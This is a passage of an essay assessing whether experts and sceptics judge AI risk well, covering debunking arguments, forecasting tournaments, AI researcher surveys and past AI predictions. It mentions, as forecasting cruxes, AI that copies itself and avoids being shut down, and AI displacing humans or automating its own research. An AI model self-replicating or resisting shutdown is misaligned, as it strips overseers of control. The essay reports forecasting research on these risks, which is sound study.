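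Academics also had a motive to avoid predicting danger. In 1973 the Lighthill report criticised AI research for not delivering what it had promised, and Britain's research council sharply cut the field's funding. Researchers who lived through such an "AI winter" learned to avoid grand predictions, including predictions of danger. This motive probably matters less now that money for AI is plentiful.

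### Trains, electricity and the end of the world

Some sceptics think fear of AI is only the latest panic about a new technology. The investor Sarah Guo told a *New York Times* conference that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would be the end of the world. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* attributes such fears to a general dislike of uncertainty and to status quo bias, the tendency to overvalue what we already have.

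People did fear trains. Doctors wrote in medical journals that the speed and shaking could injure the brain, and the press warned of passengers who suddenly turned violent. Electricity frightened New Yorkers in 1889, after the worker John Feeks died in a tangle of overhead wires, and they demanded that the companies put the wires underground. But people feared injury and death on a small scale, and no credible expert seems to have predicted that trains or electricity would wipe out humanity.

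The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a closer match. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists examined the danger and agreed there was none. AI researchers have reached no such agreement, and some of the most cited are among those raising the alarm.

Sceptics also cite the year 2000 bug. Older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so people feared that banks, power grids and aircraft would fail when 1999 became 2000. Little went wrong, but programmers had spent years repairing the software, so the bug is a poor example of a false alarm. Schubert counts the fear as a case of sleepwalk bias. The bug is also a poor guide to AI, since programmers knew how to fix it.

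Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, most of them religious. By Laplace's rule, 200 failures and no successes give the next prediction about a 0.5% chance of coming true. But no such list could include a success, because nobody would have survived to record it. The failures are still evidence against prophecies based on scripture, but only weak evidence about a warning that describes a mechanism and is open to experiments that could count against it.

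The sceptics' explanations don't fit together very well either. Grba thinks people who worry about AI are in love with technology, while status quo bias would make them afraid of it. A general fear of novelty also wouldn't explain why many of them want more nuclear power and genetic engineering and make an exception only for AI.

A more specific complaint is that AI safety campaigners have "cried wolf" about systems that turned out to be harmless. The complaint has some merit. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for a class of models that it thought could pose an existential risk if they went badly wrong. It set the lower limit at 10²³ computing operations in training, although companies had already released models above that limit without disaster. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 in 2019 supports the complaint less well, because the company was worried about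 misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz complains that critics accuse people of crying wolf when they have only suggested precautions. A proposal for rules isn't a prediction of disaster, but campaigners who set the limits too low will still find it harder to be taken seriously next time.

### What a debunking argument can show

Suppose you put the chance that AI is dangerous at 10%, and an expert warns you that it is. You think she would give this warning 90% of the time if AI were dangerous and 30% of the time if it weren't. Her warning should raise your estimate to 25%. Then you learn that she depends on a grant and would have warned you 90% of the time whether or not AI were dangerous. Her warning is therefore not evidence either way, and your estimate should return to 10%.

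A debunking argument removes someone's opinion as evidence, but the belief may still be true, so your estimate of the danger shouldn't fall to zero. A motive can also make testimony stronger evidence when the testimony goes against it. If an executive who would profit from calm gives a warning 30% of the time when AI is dangerous and 3% of the time when it isn't, his warning should raise your estimate from 10% to about 53%.

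Each side can debunk the other, so someone who accepted all of these arguments would have to ignore nearly everyone's opinion and look at the evidence about AI itself. A debunking argument is more useful if it predicts in which direction people's judgements are wrong, and by how much. Several of the explanations can at least be turned into predictions.

| Explanation | Likely error | What would support it |
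|---|---|---|
| Longing for immortality | Singularity too soon and too kind | Forecasters of every age expect it within their own lifetimes |
| Worried people choose safety work | Safety researchers' estimates too high | Recruits give high estimates before they start |
| Companies advertise their power | Public warnings too strong | Internal documents are calmer than public statements |
| Companies want to avoid regulation | Public warnings too weak | Internal documents are more alarmed than public statements |

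Of these biases, selection comes closest to being measurable in size as well as direction. A survey that asked a whole class of computer science students for their estimates of the risk, and then recorded who went into AI safety, would show how much to subtract from the field's average. The two commercial motives push in opposite directions, often within the same company, so they don't show whether its warnings are too strong or too weak. METR's complaint that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating is slight evidence that warnings are too weak, but it concerns one report from one company.

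## Who has judged AI progress better, sceptics or proponents?

If people systematically underrate AI, their predictions about it should be too low more often than too high. In forecasts made since 2022, sceptical forecasters have badly underestimated progress on several well-known tests. If hope or fear has carried proponents away, they should tend to predict advances too early, and over a longer period they have repeatedly expected human-level AI decades too soon. Forecasts of catastrophe can't be judged yet, because none of the important ones has reached its date.

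### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It ended a month before ChatGPT came out. The participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related dangers. They answered questions first alone and then in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Questions reaching as far as 2100 could not be scored in time to award prizes, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

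Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

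By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of them were about AI's scores on hard tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
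| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal level in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together gives the actual results a probability about 65 times as high under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four results depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The ratio is therefore weaker evidence for the specialists than it would be if the questions were independent, in which case it would be overwhelming.

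One superforecaster later recalled that many of his colleagues took recent progress in AI for the same hype that had preceded earlier disappointments. Dismissing progress as hype had been sensible for most of the field's history, but it was a mistake in 2022.

The forecasts about climate technology, by contrast, were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. So the participants did not generally underrate new technology. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Part of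 their advantage on AI may therefore come from a tendency to expect a lot of their own field rather than a better understanding of where it was going.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though such a rule works well for quantities that change slowly. The next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

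### Four months of argument

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers planned to combine specialists' knowledge with superforecasters' skill to produce estimates both groups could accept. This failed, even with bonuses for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their opinions, which is easier when nobody will check the answer for decades. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how much risk others would see. This counts against the worried participants, but the superforecasters were just as hard to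 persuade.

The format may also be to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement say they debated in writing, mostly under anonymous usernames, and could wait more than a week for a reply. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The sample of specialists also leaned towards effective altruism, since about 42% had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

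The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks with 11 people who were worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to the danger after GPT-4. Those three had underestimated how far other people would respond, as Schubert's idea of sleepwalk bias would predict.

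The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to shrink the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. They expected questions about economic effects and most measures of AI's abilities to shrink it even less.

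The two groups disagreed about what would follow from advanced AI, and misunderstanding doesn't explain the persistent gap between them. They had similar expectations of what AI will be able to do, and both put the chance of it outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at around 90%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and test scores can't show which one to use.

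### What AI researchers predict

The tournament involved only a few dozen people who knew AI well. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, describes the group's much larger surveys of people who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals. Their main question is when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

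The forecast date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the survey of December 2024, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Over those eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

Revisions that always go the same way suggest bias, because forecasters who expect to choose an earlier date soon should choose it now. Eight years without such machines should, if anything, have made the predicted date slightly later. So the researchers of 2016 and 2022 probably underestimated progress, at least by the standards of their successors. But there have been only three revisions, one of them tiny, and different people answered each time. The later researchers may also be wrong, which will become clear only when the machines arrive or after a long wait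 for them.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. Some researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close, and if anything occupations should come first. But in the 2024 survey the even-odds date for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 date for tasks. Grace (2022), who leads the surveys, had already called the 2016 difference striking, and AI Impacts still can't fully explain it. People can therefore quote the same survey to argue that experts expect superhuman machines soon or that they don't. Both dates have moved closer, though (the occupations date was 2164 in 2022), so the change over time is better evidence than either date.

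AI Impacts also asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

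### Complaints about the surveys

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He complained that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which could make almost any answer sound alarming. That is a fair criticism of those questions, but the extinction question quoted above makes no such assumption. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how humanity might die out.

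Other critics worry about who answers. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and guessed that junior people keen to be heard were more likely to respond. Effective altruist funders have provided some of the group's money. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think.

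Only about 10% of the 19,874 addresses AI Impacts wrote to for the 2024 survey replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after it removed people it had invited by mistake. In 2023 it found that most of the groups it compared had replied at similar rates, which is reassuring about seniority or country but can't rule out that worried people reply more often. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less, are probably too few in the sample. In an extreme example of how much the choice of people can matter, the audience at the Harvard event gave a median answer of between 40% and 60% to nearly the same extinction question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public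 Event*.

Dietterich's most damaging point is that few respondents analyse the question carefully before they write down a number. An experiment from the 2022 tournament supports him, at least for the public. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, and about a million times lower among people who answered with odds after seeing examples of very rare events. An employee of the institute expected specialists to be less easily swayed, since most had thought about the subject before, but this was an opinion rather than a result. The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers don't regard a catastrophe as absurd, but poor evidence about whether its probability is 1% or 10%.

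### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel so that it can score members' accuracy as events unfold. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists the members as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading companies and policy experts, with superforecasters answering alongside them. One early question was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. In November 2026, more than thirteen years before the deadline, a mathematician and a machine together found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. How the question resolves may depend on how it treats joint proofs, but the experts in the lowest quarter already look too cautious.

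In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI, defined as AI that beats a top-10% professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming it does arrive, the median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI in 2060 and AI specialists in 2046. The definitions differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable, but superforecasters as a group no longer expect it later than the experts do. The institute thinks recent test results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

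In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field looked for the source of their disagreement. He found two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent people may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People can evidently share this concern without knowing the standard argument for it, so teaching the argument might change fewer minds than its supporters hope.

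Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers largely agreed that AI would get better at programming and mathematics and gradually turn from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but their predictions diverged after that point. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable systems for their own use. If those 17 are right, outsiders will find it harder to check forecasts just when the forecasts begin to diverge.

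Researchers' opinions about policy have hardened too. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Because this is a preference, it can't be scored as right or wrong.

### Seventy years of early dates

Proponents have a long record of wrong predictions too. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, and they still can't. The ultraintelligent machine that Good expected in the twentieth century didn't arrive, nor did the AI that Yudkowsky once expected by 2025, unless one counts today's systems.

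In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The most common predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. This is a reason to doubt present-day forecasts of twenty years. But they found no sign that people chose dates so that AI would arrive within their own lifetimes, so the longing for immortality that critics see in the singularity doesn't seem to have determined the dates.

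These failures need careful interpretation because, until human-level AI exists, only forecasts that were too early can have failed. A critic who said "not for a thousand years" in 1965 can't yet be proved wrong. To compare the two sides fairly, we have to look at what machines have already done, because sceptics can be wrong about that too. Sceptics have recently done worse on this comparison. Connes thought the Millennium problems were inaccessible to computers. Chollet argued that language models would not scale to AGI, and their successors later learned to solve his own puzzles.

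Kurzweil made enough dated predictions for others to score. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and called 127 (86%) correct or essentially correct. Volunteers whom Armstrong recruited judged fewer than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 to be right, and only about a quarter of those for 2019. In many of the mistaken predictions, the technology came to exist but people took it up more slowly than he expected. For instance, he had expected most text to be dictated to computers by 2009. The same error would matter in forecasts of how quickly AI will transform an economy. His best-known prediction, that machines will reach the human level by 2029, is still open. It sounded wild in 1999, but forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys have since moved a good part of the way towards it.

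Vinge's forecast range is also still open, with four years left. If superhuman intelligence hasn't arrived by 2030, he will have been wrong by his own standard, but if the singularity came in 2035, the error would be small for a forecast made in 1993.

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that Williams says has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo foresaw the huge spending on language models and the enthusiasm for chatbots. He was too cautious about the negotiation game Diplomacy, which he expected AI to play at an expert level in 2025, but a program from Meta was beating most human players in 2022. He was further off on politics, where he imagined propaganda and censorship by AI splitting the internet into separate worlds. The story is impressive, but people remember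 it because it did well, and nobody has collected the scenarios from 2021 that turned out wrong.

His next scenario, *AI 2027*, written with four others and published in April 2025, has AI taking over AI research during 2027. When its authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario has AI matching the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months, until around March 2028. So the scenario was too fast, but a delay of one year is small next to the decades by which Simon missed. The grading mostly covers the time before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

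### Forecasts of catastrophe

The underestimate of AI's abilities does not show that sceptics have also underestimated the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were spread across the whole range of opinion about extinction.

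A rough calculation shows why better forecasts of AI's abilities would close so little of the gap. If a catastrophe requires very powerful AI, its probability is the chance that such AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. In the 2023 collaboration the sceptics put the arrival of powerful AI by 2100 at 90% and the catastrophe at 0.12%, so they must have put the second factor at about 0.13%. The worried group's figures were 88% and 20%, which make it about 23%. Convincing the sceptics that powerful AI was certain would have raised their estimate from 0.12% to 0.13%. (Medians don't multiply exactly, but the discrepancy would have to be enormous to matter here.)

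The expected timing of AGI makes more difference to estimates of the danger. When the institute asked superforecasters from the tournament to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, still below the specialists' estimate. Anyone who now expects AGI sooner because AI progress since 2022 surprised them therefore has a reason to raise their own estimate.

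Hardly anyone has tested forecasts over such long periods. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. By 2022 they could score the 25-year forecasts. Specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on the subjects where expertise had not helped.

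This gives some encouragement to AI specialists, who had an edge on the AI questions in the tournament. But Tetlock and colleagues stress that their samples were small and that the forecasters had to hurry. Specialists in 1988 could also study the countries that had already built a bomb, and they had a professional reason to see their subject as dangerous. Their scores also depended on near misses. They would have looked better still if Iran had got the bomb by 2022, but their advantage would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

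The absence of a catastrophe since these estimates were made is very weak evidence for the sceptics. A 20% risk spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 is about 0.3% a year, which gives about a 98.8% chance of four years without a catastrophe. A 0.12% risk over the same period gives a 99.99% chance. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1% more likely if the sceptics are right. They are even weaker evidence against people who think the danger will begin when machines surpass us, because those people didn't expect a catastrophe by now.
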